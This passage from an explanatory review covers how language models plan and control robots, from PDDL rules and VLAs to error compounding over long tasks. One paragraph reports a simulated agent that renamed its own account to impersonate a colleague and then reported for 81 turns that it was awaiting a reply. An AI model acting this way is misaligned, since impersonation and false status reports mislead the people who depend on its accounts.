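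The problem has outlasted those early models. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, still names physical grounding as the central bottleneck for robots that run generated code, because code is made of discrete symbols while contact and movement are continuous and uncertain. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes two newer systems. One turns generated code into a behaviour tree, a control structure that can keep checking conditions while the robot runs. In the other, a language model simulates the code before the robot runs it.

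### Writing down what each action needs and changes

A generated program checks only the conditions that the model included. Somebody can instead write down everything each action requires and changes, once per action, and software can then check any plan against those rules.

The usual language for this is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. One file, the *domain*, describes the actions. Another, the *problem*, lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents*, give a rule for heating in ALFWorld, which in shortened form is:

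```
(:action HeatObject
  :parameters (?r ?o)
  :precondition (and (canHeat ?r ?o) (holds ?o))
  :effect (isHot ?o))
```

The words with question marks are placeholders. The rule means that if ?r can heat ?o and the agent is holding ?o, heating makes ?o hot.

More generally, an action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). The action is *applicable* in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

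s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Suppose the mug is in the open microwave and the agent's hand is empty. HeatObject isn't applicable yet because the state doesn't include "holds mug". Taking the mug adds that fact and deletes the facts that the hand is empty and that the mug is in the microwave. The agent can then heat the mug.

The rules have to match the environment. In ALFWorld the agent heats a mug while holding it, whereas in VirtualHome a mug becomes hot by being inside a microwave that is switched on. A planner with the wrong rules would produce plans that suit a different environment.

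### Blocking inapplicable actions and searching ahead

Albinhassan and colleagues used a formal model, a set of PDDL rules, to block impossible actions. Each time the language model generates a token, their software lists the actions applicable in the current symbolic state and removes any token that can't continue one of them. It then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, an agent with an empty hand can't put anything anywhere. If the model gives probabilities of 0.6 to "putin", 0.3 to "grab" and 0.1 to "open" (invented numbers), the software sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. After each complete action, it uses the rules to work out the next state and a new list of possible actions.

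This is close to Grounded Decoding with a grounding function that is always 0 or 1, except that the rules can be applied to states the agent hasn't reached. SayCan's value function needs a camera image, which isn't available for future states.

The planner can therefore search ahead, which matters because an action can be possible now without helping to reach the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends partial plans, favoring continuations to which the language model assigns high probability and those that have scored well so far. The search rewards plans that reach the goal and penalizes others for their length and their estimated distance from the goal. Standard PDDL planning methods can calculate this estimate without training.

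Search could not replace the rules in ALFWorld, though. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 29.2% of tasks with search alone, slightly fewer than with the rules alone. In VirtualHome, where plans were shorter, search alone reached 99.0%.

Using rules and search together also made up for a lot of model size:

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B with rules and search | 94.5% | 90.3% |
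| Qwen3.5-9B with rules and search | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing each action from an image | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, choosing each action from an image | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The comparison somewhat favors the agents with rules. They received the goal in symbolic form, taken from the benchmark's annotations, so they never had to interpret a request. They also had a specially built exploration program for finding objects before they planned. In VirtualHome, Gemini, without any of this, did about as well as the 4B agent. The case for rules and search is much stronger in ALFWorld.

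The agents with rules failed mostly because their description of the room was incomplete or wrong. Averaged over the three model sizes, they failed 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks, all for this reason. In ALFWorld, 4.5% of tasks failed for this reason, and only another 1.0% failed with a usable description. When Qwen models chose actions directly, 48.8% of ALFWorld tasks ended without reaching the goal even though the agent could still act. Other tasks failed because the simulator couldn't carry out an action as intended.

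### Showing the planner what would happen

Rules can also inform the language model without restricting it further. GiG, the system in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, calculates the result of each currently valid action and adds the results to the prompt before the model chooses an action.

This "bounded lookahead" stops after one action. In a burger-making task, it can show that adding the top bun will cover the patty, but the model still has to infer that the cheese should go on first.

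The main test was 100 tasks of 10 to 63 steps in the cooking simulator Robotouille. Using Qwen3-235B, GiG completed 93% of them, compared with 74% for ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting. But GiG also keeps a map of the objects in the scene and warns the model when it has returned to an earlier state. It completed 90% with the warnings but no lookahead, and 80% with the lookahead but no warnings, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the lookahead.

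The benefit also depends on the model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, GiG and ReAct both completed 92% of tasks. On a harder version of Robotouille, where food cooks while the agent does other things, GiG completed 66% and ReAct 60%.

GiG scored 97% in ALFWorld with lookahead turned off, so that result is not evidence for lookahead. The researchers had to turn it off because rules can't predict what the agent will see when it opens a cabinet whose contents it doesn't know.

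### Planning backwards from the goal

Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues dealt with unknown contents by planning before they knew them. Their system, LLM-Regress, starts from the goal and works backwards, using placeholders for objects it hasn't found. If an action a can achieve part of a subgoal g, then what must hold before the action is

g′ = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet. The last action can be to put some mug ?m in some cabinet ?c, which requires holding ?m. Before that, the agent must heat ?m with some object ?r that can heat it, and before that it must pick ?m up. These three actions form a template that would suit almost any kitchen.

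The agent then explores at random until it has seen objects that could fill the placeholders. When it needs something to heat the mug, it gives GPT-4o the list of objects it has seen and asks which one would work. Liu and colleagues also call these answers affordances, but they are general facts, such as that a microwave can heat a mug, not estimates of whether this robot could do so now.

LLM-Regress completed 95% of ALFWorld tasks using about 500 tokens per task, while ReAct with the same model completed 70% using 40,000. An ordinary planner that searched forwards completed only 35%, even though it knew every object and location from the start. GPT-4o had to list all the affordances for this planner in advance, and a syntax error or a wrong affordance could spoil the plan.

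LLM-Regress completed every ALFWorld task when the researchers supplied correct affordances, but 12% when they let every action apply to every object. Some of GPT-4o's wrong answers, such as that a plate can cool bread, were reasonable but didn't match what the simulator allows.

Among the few ALFWorld tasks that failed, 32% failed because the agent hadn't explored enough, 22% because it got affordances wrong, 21% because it misread an observation and 11% because it mistranslated the goal. In a set of tabletop tasks where every object was in view, wrong affordances caused 51% of failures.

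### Who supplies the skills and the rules?

All of these systems rely on work that somebody did before the language model received its first instruction.

| System | What limits the next action | What people have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | a learned chance of success | a trained controller and value function for the skills |
| Grounded Decoding | a score for each partial command | a controller for free-form commands and a scoring function for each setting |
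| Code as Policies | the functions available | perception and movement functions, with example programs |
| ProgPrompt | the functions, plus tests during the run | the same, and a reliable record of the state |
| Albinhassan and colleagues' agent | preconditions | PDDL rules, a symbolic goal and an exploration program |
| GiG | valid actions, with predicted results where available | rules for predicting those results |
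| LLM-Regress | preconditions with placeholders | PDDL rules; the language model fills in facts about objects |

Training a value function is slow. For SayCan's skills, people watched videos of the robot and voted on whether each attempt had succeeded. A PDDL rule takes only a few lines to write and can cover objects that nobody has listed. But a rule that a drawer must be closed before the robot opens it doesn't teach the robot how to open it, so the robot must already have a controller for each action.

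Rules and value functions also capture different kinds of knowledge. A rule can state exactly that a door must be open, and software can apply it to a plan of any length, but it doesn't capture how a particular gripper tends to slip on wet glasses. A value function can learn that tendency if its training included wet glasses, though its output doesn't show which condition is unmet.

It would make sense to combine rules and value functions, using rules to reject impossible plans and value functions to choose among the possible ones. This is mathematically possible because both can act as factors in the same product. It is harder to get a value function to judge states that the robot has only predicted.

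### When the planner has the wrong picture of the room

Exact rules can make a perception error worse. Suppose Albinhassan and colleagues' agent has recorded a cabinet as open when it is shut. "Open cabinet" requires a closed cabinet, so the software blocks the action the agent needs. It allows "put mug in cabinet", which will fail. The guarantee that every plan is executable holds only if both the rules and the description of the room are right.

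Their agent is especially vulnerable because it looks first and then carries out the whole plan without looking again. To compensate, it accepts an object's location only after seeing the object from several viewpoints or interacting with it successfully, for example by picking it up and putting it back. This evidently works well in the simulators, but it can't help with an object that the model never notices. In one type of failure, a fork blended into the tabletop and was left out of the description, so no plan could include it.

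SayCan is less exact, but it takes a new image before every skill, so it can correct a bad estimate when the robot moves and the view changes. Until then, the bad estimate can send the robot the wrong way. Most of SayCan's failures on state-dependent instructions came from value functions that misjudged what was possible.

GiG tests bad perception most directly, by randomly adding or removing objects in the text observations every five steps. ReAct's success rate in Robotouille fell from 74% to 62%, while GiG's stayed at 93% because later observations corrected its map. But the valid actions and their predicted results seem to have come from the simulator's rules, which the noise probably didn't affect. A physical robot would have to infer both from the same faulty observations.

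When an action fails, LLM-Regress deletes the stored affordances behind the failed plan and records that they should not be used again. That is the right response if GPT-4o's output about what can heat a mug was wrong. But if the microwave can heat the mug and the agent has misread something else in the room, LLM-Regress will delete a true fact without correcting the error that caused the failure.

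## Do current models still need a separate layer of skills?

SayCan could choose only among skills that somebody had already trained and named. Newer systems connect a request to a movement in three other ways. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement, without naming any skills. Other systems add a planner that gives a VLA one short instruction at a time. The most recent approach uses a general vision-language model (VLM), not trained specifically for robots, that either calls skills from a library or moves the arm itself.

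### How a VLA works

Google announced the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023. As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google started with PaLM-E, a VLM that could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations. People had recorded these over 17 months by operating 13 robots remotely. The model learned to predict, from the camera image and the instruction, what the person had made the robot do next.

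RT-2 answers each prompt with a short string of numbers. Three set the gripper's position, three set its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, and RT-2 gets the same prompt again with a new image. A task such as moving a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift might take dozens of rounds. RT-2 could do this task even though its robot data included nothing about Taylor Swift, because PaLM-E had learned about her from the internet. The main argument for VLAs is that they get general knowledge from web data and also learn from demonstrations how to make movements that would be hard to describe in rules.

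Many current VLAs attach a separate action network to the VLM and produce a whole chunk of movements at once. The π models from Physical Intelligence, a company that former Google roboticists co-founded, do this by *flow matching*. Let a be the chunk that a demonstrator performed, written as a list of numbers, and let ε be a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes the two in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

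x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The action network receives x and τ along with information from the images and the instruction. It learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movements. When the robot acts, π0.5 starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, recalculating the network's output at each step and adding a tenth of it. The randomness is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators went left around a bottle and half went right, a network that learned the average would hit it.

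A VLA of this kind does not separately estimate whether a mug is graspable. It reaches for the handle because demonstrators did, so what it has learned about affordances is spread through its trained weights, where it is hard to inspect or correct. What it has learned may also not apply in a new kitchen. NVIDIA notes that a policy (any system that chooses a robot's movements) often fails when object shapes, positions or lighting differ from those in training.

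### Why a VLA can lose its place

RT-2 chooses each movement from the current image and the instruction. Suppose it is told to heat a mug and put it in the cabinet, and the mug is already inside the closed microwave. After the microwave has run and switched itself off, the camera may show the same closed door as before. The model then gets the same input before and after heating, so it has no basis for pressing start in the first case and opening the door in the second.

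A short command such as "open the microwave" avoids this problem because the image shows whether the door is open. The demonstrations also suit short commands better, because a recording of someone opening a drawer teaches the robot how to open it, but not what to do next or how to tell that the previous step is finished.

Designers can give a VLA a memory. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes RoboTTT, a robot model from Nvidia whose visual and motor context is about a thousand times longer than that of leading policies. It stores long histories in "fast weights", which change while the robot is running.

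### Adding affordances to a VLA

In *AffordanceVLA*, Yu, You and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which object to act on, where to touch it, and the object's 3D shape and placement. The action network uses these predictions, along with the model's interpretation of the scene and the robot's joint state, to guide the robot's movements.

The "where" prediction is a map over the image that gives each location a probability p of being a good place to interact. The training data mark suitable places with values of M near 1 and the rest with values near 0. The penalty for each location is

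−[M log p + (1 − M) log(1 − p)]

If M is 1 on the mug's handle, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and one of 0.1 gives 2.30, so training quickly raises the map's predictions on the handle. Because such labels don't require a robot, Yu and colleagues could use 8.8 million examples of identifying and pointing at things in images. They also generated labels automatically for existing robot data.

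They started from π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, and report these improvements over it:

| Test | Improvement over π0 |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.5% |
| RoboCasa | 4.0% |
| CALVIN | 12.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 38.2% |
| Two sets of real-robot tests | 24.7% and 85.0% |

LIBERO-Plus varies the scenes and instructions of LIBERO, so the contrast between those two rows suggests that the predictions help most when conditions differ from training. But the improvements came with both a new architecture and much more training data, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Yu and colleagues did find that manipulation kept improving as they added affordance examples, which supports their explanation.

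The map of places to touch does not estimate the probability that a grasp will succeed, as SayCan's value function does, so it can mark a mug's handle correctly even when the gripper is already full.

Physical Intelligence takes a related approach in π0.5 and the newer π0.7. According to Yu and colleagues, these models are trained to predict structured information such as bounding boxes but don't produce it when the robot runs. This is meant to keep training on movements from eroding what the VLM has already learned about images and language.

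### Adding reasoning to a VLA

*ARC* adds written reasoning instead. It automatically labels about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations with short explanations of the next action. Each explanation covers the current state, why an action is needed, what it should achieve, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. *ARC* then fine-tunes existing policies to choose movements based on these explanations. It also trains π0.5 on contradictory explanations, presumably to stop the model from ignoring the text.

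The tests below include Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, an Nvidia *world action model*, which predicts future images as well as movements.

| Test | Policy | Before | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, 120 simulated tasks | π0.5 | 28.0% | 45.3% |
| RoboLab, 120 simulated tasks | Cosmos3-Nano | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| RoboLab tasks that need reasoning | Cosmos3-Nano | 11.0% | 61.0% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 9.5% | 91.7% |

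The simulated gains on the 120-task set are a better guide than the real-robot gains to how much ARC would help with ordinary instructions. Before ARC, π0.5 failed more than 90% of the time on the real robot, so those tasks were evidently very hard for it, and much of the difficulty must have been something an explanation could fix.

While the robot runs, a separate VLM writes the explanations in the background, updating them about once a second in one example. The policy uses the latest explanation as it carries out 15 movements a second. ARC therefore partly returns to two layers, but its upper model explains the next action as well as naming it. The explanations also judge whether the task is complete, which helps track progress. But the VLM writes them from the current camera views, so it could still make a mistake when the microwave is closed.

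### A planner above a VLA

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, explicitly separates planning from movement. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, plans the task and sends instructions in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which moves the robot. The argument for this design is that the planner can keep track of the whole task while the VLA handles only the kind of short command it learned from demonstrations. Developers can also replace the planner without retraining the VLA.

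Chen, Fang and Liu tested the idea in 2026 on RoboMME, a set of manipulation tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that is now hidden or repeating a demonstrated sequence in the right order. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) describes how their system works:

1. GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, looks at stored images and chooses a subgoal.
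2. π0.5 carries it out, taking in new images as it goes.
3. After each segment of movement, a small fine-tuned VLM checks whether the subgoal is complete.
4. Astra chooses the next subgoal when the check succeeds or when certain events occur in the task.

The system completed 79.13% of episodes, 34.62 percentage points more than the best published method that received no privileged information. It called Astra an average of only 3.63 times per episode. The planner supplies the memory that π0.5 lacks, and the checker keeps the planner from moving on too early.

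In this design, the planner doesn't necessarily have information about what its VLA can do. SayCan's planner received a success estimate for every skill before choosing one, whereas Astra's evidence of whether π0.5 can reach a subgoal comes mostly from the result of the attempt.

One model can also fill several of these roles. In *Embodied-R1.5*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to act as planner, grounder and corrector. As planner, it breaks the task into steps. As grounder, it writes coordinates for the relevant part of an object, such as a spout or a button, or a path for the gripper to follow. As corrector, it judges whether the step worked, identifies what went wrong and suggests a repair, which becomes part of the input for the next plan.

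Robot datasets mostly record successes, so Yuan and colleagues had to create failures for the corrector to learn from. They introduced errors into correct plans by leaving out a step, adding an unnecessary one, swapping two, or changing an object or action. For movement failures, they cut videos short, changed descriptions and disturbed objects in simulators. This produced roughly 800,000 questions about whether a failure had occurred, where it was and how to fix it.

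Yuan and colleagues report that the model completed tasks such as making milk tea, sweeping up rubbish and stacking cups without human help. It averaged 70.4% across 21 tests of embodied reasoning, well ahead of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and GPT-5.4. But those tests mostly consist of questions about images and plans, so the average doesn't measure how often a robot completes its tasks. When Yuan and colleagues added an action network, the resulting VLA scored 92.4% on one set of simulated manipulation tasks, more than 20 points above π0.5. This suggests that a model that can already identify where to touch objects needs less robot data to learn how to move.

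### A general model with a library of skills

In *HomeBody* (September 2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech asked whether a capable planner still needs a VLA beneath it. They connected Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with skills for navigating, picking, placing, opening drawers and taking objects out of them. Astra chooses a skill and its target, such as an object in the camera image, and the skill returns a report of what happened.

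The robot first explores the kitchen, recording video, laser scans and its own position while Astra chooses where to look. Astra then uses this data to build a 3D simulation of the room. When somebody later gives the robot a task, it can consult the simulation and stored images to find things outside its current view.

In a demonstration, Huh and colleagues gave the robot two requests in a kitchen it hadn't encountered before. One was to gather all the coffee bags and throw away the spoiled milk and juice cartons. The other was to fetch some forgotten medicine, which was in a closed drawer, and get rid of a carton. The robot found the right drawer from its stored images, opened it with its right hand, delivered the medicine, and later threw away the carton with its left hand.

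It did this without any training in that kitchen, and Huh and colleagues didn't train a new policy. Two demonstrations show that such a sequence is possible, but they are too few to show how often it works. Without a matched VLA for comparison, we also can't tell whether removing that layer helped. The robot seems to be slow at some steps, since the video of it taking an object from a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times, compared with 1.25 times for the other skills.

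HomeBody gets its information about affordances from a skill library, which fixes the types of action available; a spatial memory, which shows where they might apply; and a report on each attempt, which shows whether it worked. If the robot fails to hook a drawer handle, for example, Astra can then choose differently. The designer no longer has to train a value function for each skill, but the robot may have to fail before it learns that an action is impossible.

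### A general model that moves the arm itself

Astra can also work without the library. Shortly after its release, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested it on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks for a two-armed robot (2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*).

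At each turn, Astra received three camera views, the robot's measured position and a written history. It replied with a target position, rotation or gripper opening for one or both arms. Ordinary software planned a path to the target, moved the robot and reported how far the robot ended up from the target. Astra could make up to 100 such calls per episode. Each task was run for 50 episodes, for a total of 2,100 trials.

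Astra completed more tasks on average than any of the 40 publicly listed policies. The table gives success rates by task type for Astra, three of those policies, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model that used the same controls.

| Model | Average | Generalization | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.48% | 30.50% | 4.00% | 8.25% | 38.67% | 31.00% |
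| DM0.5 | 19.34% | 10.95% | 16.75% | 19.50% | 47.44% | 2.08% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.88% | 12.83% | 20.42% | 32.25% | 7.33% | 1.58% |
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 8.17% | 5.50% | 14.67% | 4.56% | 1.67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.67% | 2.75% |

Astra's lead depends on the open-ended tasks, where the trained policies almost always fail. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. On long-horizon tasks, which matter most for household chores, GalaxeaVLA succeeded about four times as often as Astra. A trained policy can also do well on memory tasks, as DM0.5 does, even though π0.5 doesn't.

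The contrast is clearer in individual tasks. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging blocks to form the largest number, while no trained policy exceeded 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best policy did so 59.3% of the time.

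Astra had a much larger advantage on RoboLab, another simulated benchmark. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.1% for Astra, or 69.2% with ten times the budget, compared with 28.0% for π0.5. On the same 120 tasks, ARC raised π0.5's success rate to 45.3%. If the test conditions were comparable, teaching π0.5 to use written reasoning closed more than half of the gap to Astra's 57.1%. Much of Astra's advantage may therefore come from understanding the task rather than from moving the arm better.

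*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues and an Nvidia study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang as evidence that Astra has beaten state-of-the-art VLAs at manipulation. It also mentions that Argon, a general Google model, taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game. So this ability isn't limited to one company's model, although GPT-5.5's results show that it's recent.

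Tests on physical robots point to the same weakness in fine control. *VICTR* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Astra wrote its own control software, then directed two arms in bursts of one to three seconds. The study found that Astra planned capably but that trained policies were still better at physical execution. *MotorMind* (2026) analyzed the failures of general VLMs in more detail and found that they often picked the wrong object or location, wrongly decided that a task was finished, or kept trying motions that didn't work. Repeating failed motions is a problem for any design that discovers affordances by trying actions, because a failure report is only useful if the model can come up with a better action.

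### Speed and cost

A VLA is clearly faster. π0.5 with ARC makes 15 movements a second, while *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅 (Huxiu), cites 18.56 seconds for one response from Astra. At that rate, the 100 calls that Zhang and colleagues allowed per episode would take about half an hour. The article also reports that Astra put blocks in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but once spent four hours and $55 putting a pen in a holder. By comparison, a loading step on a BMW production line has to take 37 seconds.

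Costs vary a lot between tests. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, puts direct control of a real two-armed robot at about $5 per episode, which is affordable in a laboratory but far too expensive for a routine chore such as putting away a mug. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

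The obvious remedy is to use Astra less often. Chen, Fang and Liu's system took 80.84 seconds per episode, with Astra making only a few decisions and π0.5 carrying out most of the actions between them. Astra can also review the actions a VLA proposes. In one test that the 虎嗅 article describes, this raised success from 5.83% to 25.83% without new data or retraining.

Robot companies seem to be moving towards this kind of division. 第一财经 (Yicai) reports in *Astra上线近90天后，机器人"大脑"企业心态变了* (2026) that several Chinese firms now build systems around Astra while still developing their own control models. The firms broadly agree that Astra is good at understanding and planning but slow, expensive to run and incapable of delicate manipulation. They have an interest in saying that their own models are still needed, but the test results mostly support them.

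### What the comparisons can decide

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a robot can do something useful without a learned skill layer, since Astra had none and completed hundreds of trials. But their benchmark compares Astra with trained policies, not with Astra directing a trained policy, so it can't show whether adding skills would have helped. The comparison is also not quite even, because Astra received a written description of each task and how it was scored, and nobody reran the trained policies with that text.

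*Atomic Policy* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the skill layer. On a simulated tabletop task that required precise grasps, Astra succeeded 52% of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 60% when it planned and checked the work while trained skills carried out the movements. The difference is about four successes in 50 episodes, which would be weak evidence if other studies didn't show a similar pattern. On a simpler task, pushing blocks across a flat surface, direct control succeeded 98.0% of the time and the skill system 86.3%, but a different model planned for the skill system.

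A library can even make things worse if its interface is poor. When Toropov had Astra choose predefined motions from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test, whereas direct control had reached 90% on the harder one. The library may have offered the wrong motions, or the text may have left out details that Astra could see in the images. Anthropic also found that a model's ability depends heavily on how researchers connect it to the robot. Its models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller.

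Even under "direct control", Astra also had considerable help from lower-level software. Zhang and colleagues' software converted Astra's targets into joint movements, which is much easier for a fixed arm than for a robot that has to keep its balance. When the robotics company Galbot tested Astra on humanoids in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), pretrained controllers handled the whole-body movement. With these controllers, Astra outperformed the baseline methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

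For now, a general model can often replace the layer that decides what to do with an object, provided that time and money aren't tight. The case for trained control is strongest where the robot has to balance, react quickly or fit parts together. This could change soon. GPT-5.5 completed fewer than 1% of RoboDojo trials, while Astra completed 22% with the same controls. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) includes a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its tests on a simulated humanoid.

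## Why does success fall as the sequence of actions gets longer?

Whether a robot draws on a library of skills or moves its own arm, a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has N necessary steps, each succeeds with the same probability p, and the outcome of one step has no effect on the others. The task then succeeds with probability

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^N

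The table shows how quickly this falls. The heated-mug plan in ALFWorld has seven steps.

| Success per step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 70% | 36% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 693 steps |

The last column gives N = ln s / ln p, the solution to p^N = s, with s = 0.5 and the result rounded up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests understate progress. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but can complete tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate.

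### Adding recovery

The formula assumes that any error ruins the task, but a robot that misses a mug can often try again. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step then turns out well if the agent gets it right the first time or repairs the mistake:

P(step turns out well) = (1 − e) + e × r = 1 − e(1 − r)

With a 5% error rate per step and no repairs, an agent completes a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it repairs 80% of its errors, each step has a 99% chance of success (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), and the agent completes the task 82% of the time (0.99^20). Repairing 80% of errors therefore has the same effect as cutting the error rate from 5% to 1%.

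This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that the agent repairs a mistake before the next step, that the repair has no side effects, and that there is always enough time for it. It also still assumes that errors are independent.

An 80% repair rate may be optimistic too. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a stronger model judged that the small model Qwen3-8B repaired only about 19% of its erroneous steps in tool-use tasks. At that rate, the formula gives a 44% chance of completing 20 steps, not much better than with no repairs.

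An agent may also carry on for several steps before it notices a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with three states, which are clean, contaminated and failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step. A contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good and a chance r of becoming clean again. Over 100 steps, raising r from 0 to 25% increases the share of runs that haven't failed from about 10% to about 60%.

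These numbers are illustrative. In this model, noticing a mistake late does little harm as long as the agent can still fix it. Each contaminated run is eventually either repaired or fails permanently, and the probability of repair is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 83%. Using 83% as the repair rate in the simpler formula gives 0.995^100 = 61%, almost the same answer.

### When a mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar

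Real errors often depend on each other. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns all followed from the same earlier mistake, so it would be wrong to count them as 81 separate chances to fail.

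The classic analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's own actions determine which states it sees next. An expert who always grasps a mug cleanly never demonstrates what to do when the gripper gets stuck behind the handle. If the learner gets stuck there, it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

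Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in states the expert visits. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a mistake at step t costs 1 at that step and every later one, or T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all the steps gives a rough version of the argument:

expected extra cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

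With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound εT² is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200 steps, so doubling the length quadruples the bound. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected number of affected steps would be 0.1 for the shorter task and 0.2 for the longer one.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. It occurs in some problems, but a robot that drifts a centimetre off course and then returns accumulates much less error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the extra factor of T to the learner's inability to get back on track. The result is most relevant to vision-language-action models, which learn from demonstrations. It applies only by analogy to a general language model not trained to copy an expert at the task.

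### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states.
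4. Add these examples to the data, retrain the learner and repeat.

If the learner keeps getting its gripper stuck behind the handle, the training data will soon include examples of how to free it. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

Ross and colleagues guarantee that the expected extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in states that the learner itself visits. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But if the learner drops the only egg, even the expert can't finish the omelette, and the mistake adds more cost the more steps remain. In such cases u can grow with T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

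DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that somebody knows how to undo. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, a learner that can ask an expert questions does no better than one that simply copies the expert. DAgger also has a practical drawback for robots, since somebody has to let the robot get into trouble and then label what it should have done.

### Can models carry out a plan they already have?

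Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. Because the model was given both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), the test measured only execution.

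Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect at the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

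Success might fall because the growing text is harder to process, or because the model's own mistakes in that text lead to more mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They varied the share of errors while keeping the history's format and number of turns the same.

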